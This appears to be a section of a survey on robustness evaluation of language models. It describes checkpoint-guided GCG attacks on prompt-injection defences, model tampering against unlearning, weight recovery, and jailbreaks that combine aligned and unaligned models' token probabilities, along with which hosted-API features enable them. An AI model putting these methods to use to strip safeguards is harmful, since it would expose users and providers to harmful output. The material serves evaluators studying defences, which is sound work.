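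## Tests that give the evaluator checkpoints, base weights or the right to modify the model

Tan and colleagues showed that a white-box test can understate the worst case, because even an attacker with the target's weights has to find an input that works. Evaluators can make that search easier with access most attackers lack, such as checkpoints from the target's training or permission to modify the model. These tests find many more weaknesses, but it is less clear how much such weaknesses should count against a robustness claim.

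### How checkpoints guide a search

*Alignment Under Pressure* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025; since retitled *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*) tested two defences against prompt injection. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only in a marked part of its input. SecAlign adds direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer answering the user's request over obeying an instruction planted in the data. SecAlign's developers had reported that the GCG attack succeeded 0% of the time on one defended model and 1% on another.

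GCG starts from a meaningless string and makes small changes, keeping those that make the attacker's chosen answer more likely. On a well-defended model, the search often stalls because almost every small change leaves that answer about as unlikely as before. The defence's training consists of hundreds of small updates. Yang and colleagues first attack the model from before these updates, where the search is easy, then start the attack on a slightly later checkpoint from the text they found. The text usually works less well there, but a few changes make it effective again. They repeat this until they reach the finished model.

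A rough calculation suggests why this helps. Let f(s; θ) be the log-probability that a model with weights θ gives the attacker's answer to the text s, and let ℓ be the quantity that the defence's training tries to reduce. After one update of size η, the new weights θ′ give

f(s; θ′) ≈ f(s; θ) − η ∇f(s; θ) · ∇ℓ(θ)

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. The defence is designed to make the last term lower f, but a small η means that f falls only slightly. A text that worked before the update should therefore be close to one that works after it. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition and not as a proof, since it assumes that the best text changes gradually as the weights change.

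Their experiments support it, though. Extra computation explains little of the improvement, because ordinary GCG did hardly any better with the same total number of steps. Starting GCG from a text that had already beaten the finished model on a different sample wasn't enough either, raising the success rate on one SecAlign model only from 6% to 16%. When they tried texts from intermediate checkpoints on the finished model, those from later checkpoints drew more of its attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) away from the user's request and towards the planted instruction. The search was therefore already making progress against the finished model while it was still running on earlier checkpoints.

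### Results against the two defences

In the main test, the planted instruction was to print a particular harmless word. The attack succeeded if the answer began with that word, so scoring needed no judge. The table gives the results against SecAlign on 50 samples per model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Starting model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with as many steps as the checkpoint attack | GCG through the checkpoints |
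|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6% (2–16) | 12% (6–24) | 88% (76–94) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18% (10–31) | 22% (13–35) | 96% (87–99) |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 32% (21–46) | 32% (21–46) | 84% (71–92) |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as a rise from near zero to as much as 96%. That slightly overstates the rise, because the 96% is for Mistral, where their own run of ordinary GCG reached 18%. The near-zero figures come from SecAlign's developers. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to the original test code, which searched for attacks using one prompt template and then tested them using another. Some of the defence's apparent strength therefore probably came from a faulty test. Even so, using checkpoints added 52 to 76 percentage points over ordinary GCG with the same number of steps, far more than sampling error could explain.

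Against StruQ, the checkpoint attack succeeded at least 90% of the time on all three models. The attack also worked with BEAST, a search method that doesn't use gradients. On 20 samples, BEAST never succeeded against the finished SecAlign model directly, but it succeeded 80% of the time when it went through the checkpoints.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a single text that would work on many inputs. Such a text is more worrying than one that works on a single input, because an attacker could prepare it once and reuse it. They prepared one for each SecAlign model using ten samples and tried it on 198 others, where it succeeded between 75% and 90% of the time. Ordinary GCG never exceeded 4% in this test.

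The paper calls its three starting models "base" or "undefended", but all were instruction-tuned. "Undefended" means without special training against prompt injection, not unaligned. The results therefore concern attackers who hold the target's aligned ancestor and the checkpoints in between, and don't show what an attacker could do starting from a true base model.

The evidence on jailbreaks is thinner. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further to refuse harmful requests and repeated the comparison with a much shorter attack text. The ordinary attack already succeeded 56% of the time, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and using checkpoints raised this to 68%. On a stricter scale from 0 to 1, which scores how fully the answer meets the harmful request, the average rose from 0.34 to 0.50. This is a real improvement if it holds up, but much smaller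 than the effect on prompt injection.

### Taking the extra access away

The current version of the paper treats checkpoints as something developers have and real attackers don't. This isn't quite right for defences like StruQ and SecAlign, whose code and training data are public. Yang and colleagues, who are outsiders, made their checkpoints by running the training themselves. They also tested two attackers with less access.

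The first has the weights from before and after the defence's training, but nothing in between. This attacker can make substitute checkpoints by interpolation, which means mixing the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ_before + t × θ_after, for t between 0 and 1

Attacks using interpolated models as stepping stones succeeded on 18 of 20 samples (90%, with a 95% interval from 69.9% to 97.2%). The 88% success rate for real checkpoints on the same defended model is a poor comparison because it comes from 50 samples. In a separate test on 20 samples, real checkpoints succeeded every time, with an interval from about 84% to 100%. The two methods could be equally good, or interpolation could be noticeably worse. Interpolation took fewer than half as many search steps.

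*WARP* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, estimating from a model's weights the mixture of data used to fine-tune it. On a small GPT-2 model, interpolated points gave an average error of 0.117, compared with 0.138 for real checkpoints. The paper attributes this to real training being noisy, while an interpolated path is smooth. That may also be why the attack needed fewer steps.

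If interpolation works this well in general, a developer gains little by hiding checkpoints once both ends of the path are public. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) notes that both ends are usually public for open models, and gives DeepSeek-R1 and its base model as an example. But interpolation requires the target's own weights, so it doesn't threaten a model offered only as a service.

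The second attacker can only send queries to the target, and prepares the attack on another defended model. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, released by other researchers, which combines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a newer version of SecAlign. A text prepared using checkpoints on the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded against it 63.9% of the time (57.2% to 70.2%). Texts prepared on Mistral and Qwen models never succeeded. A text prepared with ordinary GCG on the related Llama model also never succeeded, but it had already failed on the model used to prepare it.

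In the game's notation, the gain from relatedness is about 64 points, far above the 13 points estimated from Tan and colleagues' GCG results. Texts prepared on Mistral and Qwen worked well on those same models, so weak attacks don't explain their zeros. But the 64-point figure comes from only one target and one planted instruction. Mistral and Qwen also split text into tokens and mark the parts of a prompt differently from Llama, and either difference could stop an attack from carrying over even if the models had much the same weaknesses. A fairer comparison would use an unrelated model that shares Llama's tokens and prompt format.

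### Changing the model instead of the input

An evaluator can also modify the model directly instead of searching for an attack input. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, borrow from safety engineering the rule that buildings should withstand loads well beyond those expected in use. They wanted to measure the danger from open weights, which anyone can retrain, and to find out whether tampering can predict input-based attacks that nobody has invented yet.

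The study applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology through training. Eight checkpoints from each method and one public model made 65 targets. The study tested each target with five attacks through inputs and six kinds of tampering, which ranged from disturbing the model's hidden states and deleting its least important weights to brief fine-tuning. An attack succeeded if it restored the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25% and the original model scored 70%. The table gives results for the best checkpoint from four of the methods.

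| Unlearning method | Accuracy before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (circuit breakers) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 models. They then compared fine-tuning with an attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The researchers building the defences had not seen the details of this attack. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

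So fine-tuning gave a fairly reliable upper bound on the success of input attacks. Extra access can't weaken the best possible attack, but a particular fine-tuning run can still do worse than an input attack, as the five exceptions for the UK AISI attack show.

A ceiling from tampering tests may also be a poor predictor of how well a defence resists input attacks. Representation rerouting barely weakened under input attacks but lost almost all its protection under tampering, while random misdirection was weaker against input attacks and held up better against tampering. Ranking the two methods by their tampering results would therefore give the wrong order for a hosted model. Milder tampering predicted input attack results better. When Che and colleagues disturbed models' hidden states, removed some weights or fine-tuned the models on unrelated text, those that recovered more knowledge also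 tended to recover more under input attacks. Removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still had some predictive value for the UK AISI attack.

Tampering attacks can add some information for an evaluator who already runs several input attacks. Che and colleagues fitted statistical models that used the results of some attacks to predict the result of the worst input attack. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the models could use tampering attacks as well as input attacks. Tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions for the average input attack. Che and colleagues suspect that the gain would be larger for genuinely new attacks, because the input attacks in the study closely resemble each other, but this is untested, though plausible.

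The researchers repeated the comparison for jailbreaks on nine public versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning again exceeded the best input attack, except on a version already trained to comply with everything. With only nine models, tampering results showed no clear correlation with results from the main input attacks. They did correlate with results from a commercial multi-turn attack, but didn't give an upper bound on its success. Tampering results on one set of biology questions were also mostly a weak guide to results on a different biology test from UK AISI. All the models shared one ancestor, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for other families.

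The tampering figures apply directly to models with open weights because they measure what an attacker could recover by retraining a copy, which was usually most of the missing knowledge. A single fine-tuning update restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The one method that mostly resisted retraining, tamper attack resistance, had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

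### Recovering a model the developer kept private

Interpolation needs the earlier weights, so a developer might respond by releasing only the aligned model. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, found that this can fail when several fine-tuned siblings are public. Their method applies to models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap technique that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a simple form. If W is the hidden original matrix, sibling i has

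W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where Mᵢ has low rank, meaning that a few patterns repeated across its rows and columns account for all of it. The attacker sees only the sums W′ᵢ. With one sibling, there are countless ways to split the sum into an original and a simple change. But the same W has to fit every sibling, and with enough of them a search can find it almost exactly.

Five siblings were enough for an image classifier and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the language model Mistral-7B, the method used 12 siblings after supervised fine-tuning and eight after preference training. Compared with taking one sibling as a guess, it reduced the typical squared error in the weights by a factor of between ten million and a trillion. The recovered models wrote text very similar to the original's. The method works without training data and without running the model. It can also detect a model with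 a different parent, because the weights of two siblings differ by a low-rank matrix, which is generally not true of models with different parents.

The attack needs several models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same hidden parent. Horwitz and colleagues left models with fully retrained weights as an open and probably harder problem. They also knew of no developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of a major model. The hidden models in their test were public ones that they had set aside. The result shows that alignment through LoRA doesn't reliably conceal the earlier weights, but it doesn't show that anyone has recovered a private base model.

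Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, propose a defence against the attack, which they describe as still the state of the art in weight recovery. The developer removes the most important components from the published weights and supplies them only to authorised users, with keys in secure hardware. In tests on Stable Diffusion, the recovery method no longer got close to the original weights. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples was more effective, raising a score for how well images match their captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the unprotected model. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance but no formal guarantee. The defence is unsuitable for an ordinary open release, since anyone without a key gets a broken model.

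The other approach is to approximate the base model without recovering its exact weights. In August 2025, Jack Morris, a researcher at Meta and Cornell Tech, tried to undo the alignment of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose base version OpenAI had not published. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), he assumed that the model retained most of what it had learned in pretraining, and that a little further training on ordinary web text would bring it out. The resulting model continues text freely, answers requests that the original refuses, and reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried.

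Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution, meaning its pattern of predictions, "with some error", but not its weights. Some alignment remained, since the new model could still act like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation. The size of the error is hard to judge without the real base model for comparison. The copy may well be good enough for an attacker who only wants text without refusals, but that doesn't show whether it could replace the real base model at the start of an interpolated path. Evaluators could easily test this on a model whose base version is public.

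### Should tests be stronger than real attacks?

Such tests are useful largely because they help show whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the search was weak. Schwinn and colleagues recall that researchers checked this for image classifiers by letting an attack change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so a failure meant that the evaluation was flawed. Automated attacks on language models are too weak for this check, but checkpoints can serve a similar purpose. Yang and colleagues' attack uses them to find an input that works on the final, unmodified target, which proves that ordinary GCG had missed a working input. Someone with a better search method or a luckier starting point might find such an input without checkpoints.

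Checkpoints are a by-product of training, so a developer can run the test before release, while the model can still be changed. When Yang and colleagues included the attack texts they had found in the training of a SecAlign model, the checkpoint attack's success rate on 20 new samples fell from 100% to 50%. Texts from ordinary GCG lowered it only to 85%. The trial was small and always used the same planted instruction, so it suggests that the stronger test produces more useful training material but doesn't show how far the improvement would generalise.

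Some developers already give outside testers more access than the public gets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving US and UK government teams access to its systems at various stages of development. UK AISI says its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. This access may fall far short of giving testers the weights, but testers used it to find serious problems. CyberScoop reported that one was a jailbreak so general that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. The arrangement is voluntary. In September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and so lost the chance to influence the safeguards it launched with.

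The argument against these tests is that almost every defense fails them, so they don't help anyone choose between defenses. On the Mistral model, ordinary GCG succeeded 88% of the time against StruQ and 18% against SecAlign. With checkpoints, the figures were 100% and 96%. A developer who saw only the results with checkpoints might conclude that SecAlign was hardly worth using, even though it is a large improvement against attackers who don't have checkpoints.

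Tampering tests carry the same risk for hosted models. Suppose a company offers a model only as a service, without fine-tuning, and requires it to score below 33% on Che and colleagues' biology questions after any attack. Against their input attacks, the best versions from five of the eight unlearning methods would pass, though two of those five can barely write fluent text. If the test included tampering, none would pass, and the company would reject three usable defences because of attacks its users can't carry out. Whether it should reject them depends on how likely the weights are to leak, which the test doesn't measure.

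Another, less demanding way to make tests harder is to adapt the attack to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the work by Nasr and colleagues that Dongol cites, did this and concluded that current robustness evaluations "yield misleading results". If an adaptive attack succeeds using only the access that real attackers have, evaluators don't need to argue further that the result is relevant. Evaluators should probably try this first. But a failed adaptive attack still leaves doubt about whether the evaluator searched well enough, and extra access is most useful in that case.

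As with related-key attacks on AES, a test result means little unless we know what access the attacker had. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that nobody can rank jailbreak defences overall, because researchers have tested them with different access and budgets.

If a defence survives an evaluator who has the checkpoints, the earlier weights and plenty of computation, that is good evidence, though not proof, that weaker attackers will struggle. If it fails, the developer has learned that a weakness exists but not who could exploit it. The sensible next step is to remove the extra access piece by piece and see when the attack stops working. Yang and colleagues did roughly this. Their attack still worked without the real checkpoints and, when they had a closely related model to practise on, without the target's weights as well. It failed when they had only Mistral or Qwen. SecAlign's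 developers should therefore worry about attackers with a defended Llama model, which anyone can make from public weights and code.

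## Experiments that combine the outputs of aligned and unaligned models

The attacks described so far use inputs designed to make the target model comply. Attackers who can see the probability a model gives to each possible next token can instead leave the request unchanged and alter how the answer is generated. They combine the probabilities from aligned and unaligned models and sample each token from the result. Some of these attacks have succeeded more than 99% of the time, but they need access that providers of hosted models can withhold.

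### What a pair of models reveals

When a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning, the training usually rewards good answers and penalises drifting too far from the starting model. For a prompt x, it looks for the answer probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here r is the reward for answer y, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_base) over the new model's answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known solution to this problem. Define

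π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the best the training can do, and taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

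The log-ratio of aligned to base probabilities is therefore the reward, up to the scale β and a term that depends only on the prompt. Here is an invented example with β = 1 and answers one token long:

| Token | Base probability | Reward | Aligned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 60% | −1 | 17.5% | −1.23 |
| "Sorry" | 10% | +2 | 58.7% | +1.77 |
| "Well" | 30% | 0 | 23.8% | −0.23 |

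Someone who sees only the two probability columns can compute the last column. Every log-ratio is 0.23 below the true reward, so the differences in log-ratio between tokens exactly equal the differences in reward. A developer who publishes both models in effect also publishes what the training rewarded, even if the reward model stays private.

The identity is exact only if training reaches its optimum and π_base is the model that reinforcement learning started from, which is normally a fine-tuned model rather than the true base model. But *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, the one defined by its log-ratio. The identity is therefore very general, but it doesn't show whether that reward has anything to do with safety, which has to be determined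 empirically.

Mitchell and colleagues combined models for a harmless purpose, to imitate a large chat model without training one. They took the difference between the predictions of a small chat model and those of its base model, and added it to the predictions of a large base model. On average, this achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a real large chat model would have brought. The method is an approximation because the identity applies to whole answers, while the method adjusts one token at a time and ignores how each choice affects later ones.

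### Reversing alignment with the base model

*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines an aligned model with its base model to produce harmful output. The paper first tested whether the log-ratio of the aligned model's probabilities to the base model's behaves like a safety reward, and found that it was generally higher for safe answers to harmful queries than for harmful answers. The attack then pushes the base model's predictions away from the aligned model's, which imitates training the base model to minimize that reward. It needs no training, but it does need both models' probabilities for every token in a shared vocabulary.

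The experiments used four pairs of 7B models, harmless and harmful queries from three datasets, and two automated classifiers to flag harmful answers. The table gives average rates of harmful answers when the model writing them was instructed to be malicious. The third column of figures is for a control that contrasts the base model with itself under a benign instruction.

| Family | Aligned model alone | Base model alone | Base model against itself | Base model against aligned model |
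|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The paper describes this as doubling the base models' harmfulness, but that is true only for Alpaca; the other three increased by 64% to 76%. The control matters more for robustness claims because it shows what an attacker could do with the base model alone. Adding the aligned model contributed another 6 to 10 points. Zhou and colleagues say that the attack makes a base model more harmful and isn't merely a way past the aligned model's safeguards. So the advice to "just use the base model" is mostly right here, except that the aligned model makes the base model somewhat more dangerous.

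A shared vocabulary seems to have mattered more than belonging to the same model family. The Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca families split text into the same tokens, so Zhou and colleagues could combine outputs across them. The Llama 2 base model produced harmful answers 42.2% of the time when paired with its own chat version and 41.3% when paired with the Llama 1 family's aligned model. The Llama 1 base model produced them slightly more often with the Llama 2 chat model (33.5%) than with its own family's aligned model (32.0%). Using a model from the same family therefore made little difference in those two cases, although both base models produced noticeably fewer harmful answers with the Alpaca family's aligned model.

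Zhou and colleagues also trained a series of increasingly safe models from one base model and attacked each one. Up to a point, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful the combination became. This is better evidence for West and Aydin's alignment paradox than their own illustrations, because only the strength of the alignment varied. However, the pattern did not hold for the safest models, whose combinations tended to give short answers with little harmful content. All the models in the series also came from one dataset and one training method.

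The attack doesn't always work. When Wang and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's answers scored 1.26 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, below the aligned model's 3.04 without the attack.

### Steering a large model with a small pair

An attacker may not have the target's base model, or may want the abilities of a target too large to retrain cheaply. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a small aligned model and a copy of it fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The attacker uses the difference between the two small models to estimate how alignment changed the large one, then applies that difference in reverse to the large model's probabilities.

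This works partly because much of alignment's effect is at the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that safe and unsafe Llama 2 models differed most on the first few tokens and much less on later ones. The small pair therefore influences the opening most, and the large model's own predictions dominate after that.

Against Llama-2-70B-Chat, the attack raised the success rate on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, from 0.2% to 99.2%. But the small unsafe model alone succeeded 96.5% of the time, so the target added less than 3 points. The target had a larger effect on how harmful the answers were, which GPT-4 rated at 3.47 on average for the small model and 4.07 for the combined model.

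The paper reports attack success rates above 99% on five models from three organisations. Three of these models complied with 68% to 92% of the AdvBench requests even without the attack, so the two Llama 2 models are the real test of its effectiveness.

A base model helped the attack much less than a model stripped of its refusals. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned unsafe model with the small Llama 2 base model, the success rate against the 70B target fell to 35.7%. A retrained model with only 1.3 billion parameters reached 74.0%. For this attack, a developer who publishes a small aligned model but keeps the base model private is therefore withholding the one that is less useful to an attacker.

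Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, explain such attacks as a way of combining forecasts. The target model is like an expert forecaster who always understates the chance of rain. A small unaligned model is like an amateur who is less skilled but unbiased, and a small aligned model is like a third person who predicts what the expert will say given the amateur's forecast. The gap between the amateur's forecast and the third person's estimates the expert's bias, and correcting for it gives a better forecast than the expert's own. In the attack, the models are forecasting the next token that the target would have produced without alignment.

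Lu and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the expected error by at least a fixed measure of that gap, and that no other rule can guarantee a larger reduction. The proof assumes that the small unaligned model is unbiased. They call this idealised, but show that the benefit shrinks gradually as the assumption fails. Measuring error with the loss normally used to train language models gives the weak-to-strong rule, and other measures give other rules.

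They tested a hybrid rule on two newer models, using 200 requests from each of two benchmarks. On gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, the hybrid matched the success rate of its refusal-stripped helper, while every other rule, including weak-to-strong, stayed below 30%. The earlier 99% result evidently did not carry over to models with stronger safety training. Because the hybrid only matched the helper, the target again added almost nothing to the success rate.

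A test with checkable answers gives a very different picture. Lu and colleagues took a 70B Llama model that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics, and attacked it with a pair of 8B models. These are the shares of 300 competition problems per level that each answered correctly:

| Difficulty | 8B helper alone | Hybrid attack on the 70B model | 70B model without the refusal training |
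|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 61% | 79% | 70% |
| Level 3 | 37% | 55% | 52% |
| Level 5 | 10% | 19% | 22% |

At level 3 the target contributed 18 points, and the attack recovered roughly all the ability that the refusals had hidden. Harmful-request benchmarks probably don't show this because a small unsafe model can already produce an answer that a judge will count as a success. But the refusals in the mathematics test came from a light fine-tune and may have been easier to undo than a developer's full safety training.

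### Working from a few probabilities

Wang and colleagues' JULI attack trains a small network to read the target model's token probabilities and adjust them, without using an unaligned model. The idea is that a refusal ranks harmful tokens lower but doesn't remove them. In several models, over 85% of the tokens in sample harmful answers were among the target's five most likely tokens at that position.

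Wang and colleagues restricted access to Llama-3-8B-Instruct step by step to test how much an attacker needs to see. The stricter score runs from 0 to 5, and only informative, usable answers earn points. On 120 answers marked by two of the researchers, the stricter score matched their marks more closely than the ordinary score did.

| Attacker's access | Harm score (1–5) | Stricter score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
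| No attack | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| Top 5 probabilities | 3.12 | 2.21 |
| Top 10 | 3.02 | 2.09 |
| Top 50 | 3.64 | 2.67 |
| Whole vocabulary | 4.09 | 3.05 |
| Whole vocabulary and the target's weights | 4.57 | 3.44 |

Showing probabilities for only five tokens instead of the whole vocabulary left about two-thirds of the attack's effect on the stricter score. A service that shows only a few probabilities gets much less protection than one that shows none.

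JULI scored 4.19 on the ordinary scale and 3.19 on the stricter one against Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, using the top five probabilities and no weights. The next best attack scored 1.38 on the stricter scale. A 3 on that scale means the answer meets the request but is too simple or incomplete to be likely to cause severe harm, so 3.19 shows that the refusals clearly failed but doesn't prove that the model gave dangerous help. JULI scored only 1.74 against the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash, which fits Wang and colleagues' view that the attack draws on knowledge already in the target model.

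Training the network on a related model helped the attack only a little. A network trained on the 3B Llama 3 model raised the 8B model's AdvBench harm score from 1.40 to 1.98, while one trained on the 8B model itself raised it to 4.09. Wang and colleagues call this good transferability, which seems generous, though the results on a second benchmark were better.

### What a hosted service can deny

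The attacks differ in what they require:

| Attack | Relatives held | Required from the target | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated disalignment | Base model | Probabilities for every token | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong and hybrid rule | Small aligned model and an unaligned counterpart | Probabilities for every token, and control over which token comes next | Yes |
| JULI | None | A few top probabilities, and continuation of a partly written answer | Attacker must know the target's tokens |

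Once a company has published an open model that uses the same tokens as its closed model, it can't do much to keep attackers from having a related model with a matching vocabulary. It can still hide the closed model's probabilities and prevent users from choosing tokens or writing the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues think their attack could work on closed models that reveal some probabilities, but they didn't test it. Zhou and colleagues also leave this question open.

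Access to token probabilities varies even within one company. In July 2025, Google added probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presents them as a way for developers to understand the model's choices and build more reliable applications. A user on Google's developer forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface lacks the feature. A user of an older Gemini model describes hitting a daily limit after three requests in another thread there, *Get logprobs at output token level*.

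A user thread about OpenAI's models, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page confirms only that the available parameters differ by model. Anthropic's documentation describes letting users write the start of Claude's answer, but some models reject such requests. These include Claude 4.6 and later, according to the software company Agno's changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

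### Is withholding probabilities a sound basis for a claim?

A cipher that is secure only against chosen-plaintext attacks can in principle still be useful where attackers have no decryption oracle, and a hosted model that hides its probabilities is in a similar position. This doesn't conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker may know everything about how the system works and still be unable to get the probabilities.

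The claim has to specify the restriction on the attacker's access. The term "black-box" is too vague because some papers, such as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), also use it for attackers who can see probabilities. A usable condition would name the interface, how many probabilities it shows, and whether users can start or constrain the answer. Constraints matter because they are another way to control decoding, as the title of *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) indicates.

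Attackers may also still be able to recover probabilities that a service withholds, and Zhao and colleagues cite techniques for doing so. Even repeating the same query gives some information, since a token with a probability of 1% will appear at least once in 300 independent draws about 95% of the time. But an attacker would have to repeat this throughout the answer, which would take a very large number of queries, all recorded in the company's logs. Withholding probabilities works best together with a limit on queries, and the robustness claim then depends on both.

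The more serious weakness of withholding probabilities is that it protects the service rather than the model itself. A product team can remove the protection by adding a feature that developers want, without changing any weights or rerunning any safety test. It also does nothing against ordinary jailbreak prompts. Withholding probabilities seems a good reason to exclude these attacks from a claim about a hosted model, but a poor reason to call the model itself robust.

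### Models whose weights are open

Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can see every token's probability and control every token, so a developer who publishes weights can't rule out any of these attacks. Lu and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-120b without a base model, using only the smaller gpt-oss-20b and a public version of gpt-oss-20b with its refusals removed.

Training can make the attacks harder. Zhao and colleagues retrained Llama-2-13B-Chat to make harmful answers less likely, but this lowered their own attack's success rate by only 5% to 10%. Circuit breakers did better in Wang and colleagues' tests on an 8B Llama 3 model, where the weak-to-strong attack scored 1.37 for harm on AdvBench, about the same as no attack. JULI scored 3.08 with access to the model's weights, and emulated disalignment still scored 4.28. This last score is weak evidence against circuit breakers, because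 emulated disalignment starts from the base model's predictions, which circuit breakers in the aligned model can't change.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people should reconsider releasing even safety-aligned models openly, but their own results give more reason for concern about base models, which accounted for most of the harm. For a large aligned model, the mathematics test is more worrying, because it suggests that an attacker with a much smaller unaligned relative can recover abilities that the relative lacks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that running two 7B models beside a 70B target adds about 20% to the computation, and the attacker does not have to retrain the target. Withholding the small unaligned model would deprive attackers of their most convenient tool, but anyone with the resources to retrain the large model could still do so.

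## Experiments on distilled copies

Hiding a model's weights and token probabilities doesn't stop anyone from saving its answers and training another model on them, and developers have reported that rivals do this on a large scale. In this process, called distillation, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the copy is the student. An attacker might want a student that has the teacher's knowledge without its refusals, to produce harmful text, or one that refuses much as the teacher does, to practise jailbreaks. So it matters whether distillation removes the safeguards and whether the student helps in attacking the teacher.

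### The ChatGPT conjecture

When Zou and colleagues introduced the GCG attack in 2023, they found that adversarial text developed on open models, including Vicuna, also worked on ChatGPT. They suggested that this might be because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. This was a guess about a single case, since they had no version of Vicuna trained on other data for comparison.

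Later work has not settled the conjecture. Lin et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that optimised attack text overfits the parameters of the model it was prepared on, which limits its transfer. If so, a copy that merely answers like the target may be of little use for GCG. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes such text as often transferable, but says the field lacks a rigorous analysis of when and why. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would need to train a model on the target's outputs and compare how well attacks prepared on it before and after that training transfer to the target.

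### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran that test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*). They first measured a correlation across 20 aligned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests produced 10,329 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest.

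To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its hidden state at the end of each one, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts with the closest hidden states. Two models are similar if their lists agree:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

G and G′ are the two models' sets of neighbouring prompts. If the sets share s of their 100 prompts on average, the similarity is s / (200 − s). A score of 0.28 means about 44 shared neighbours, compared with about one expected by chance. The measure works for models with different sizes and vocabularies because it never compares their hidden states directly.

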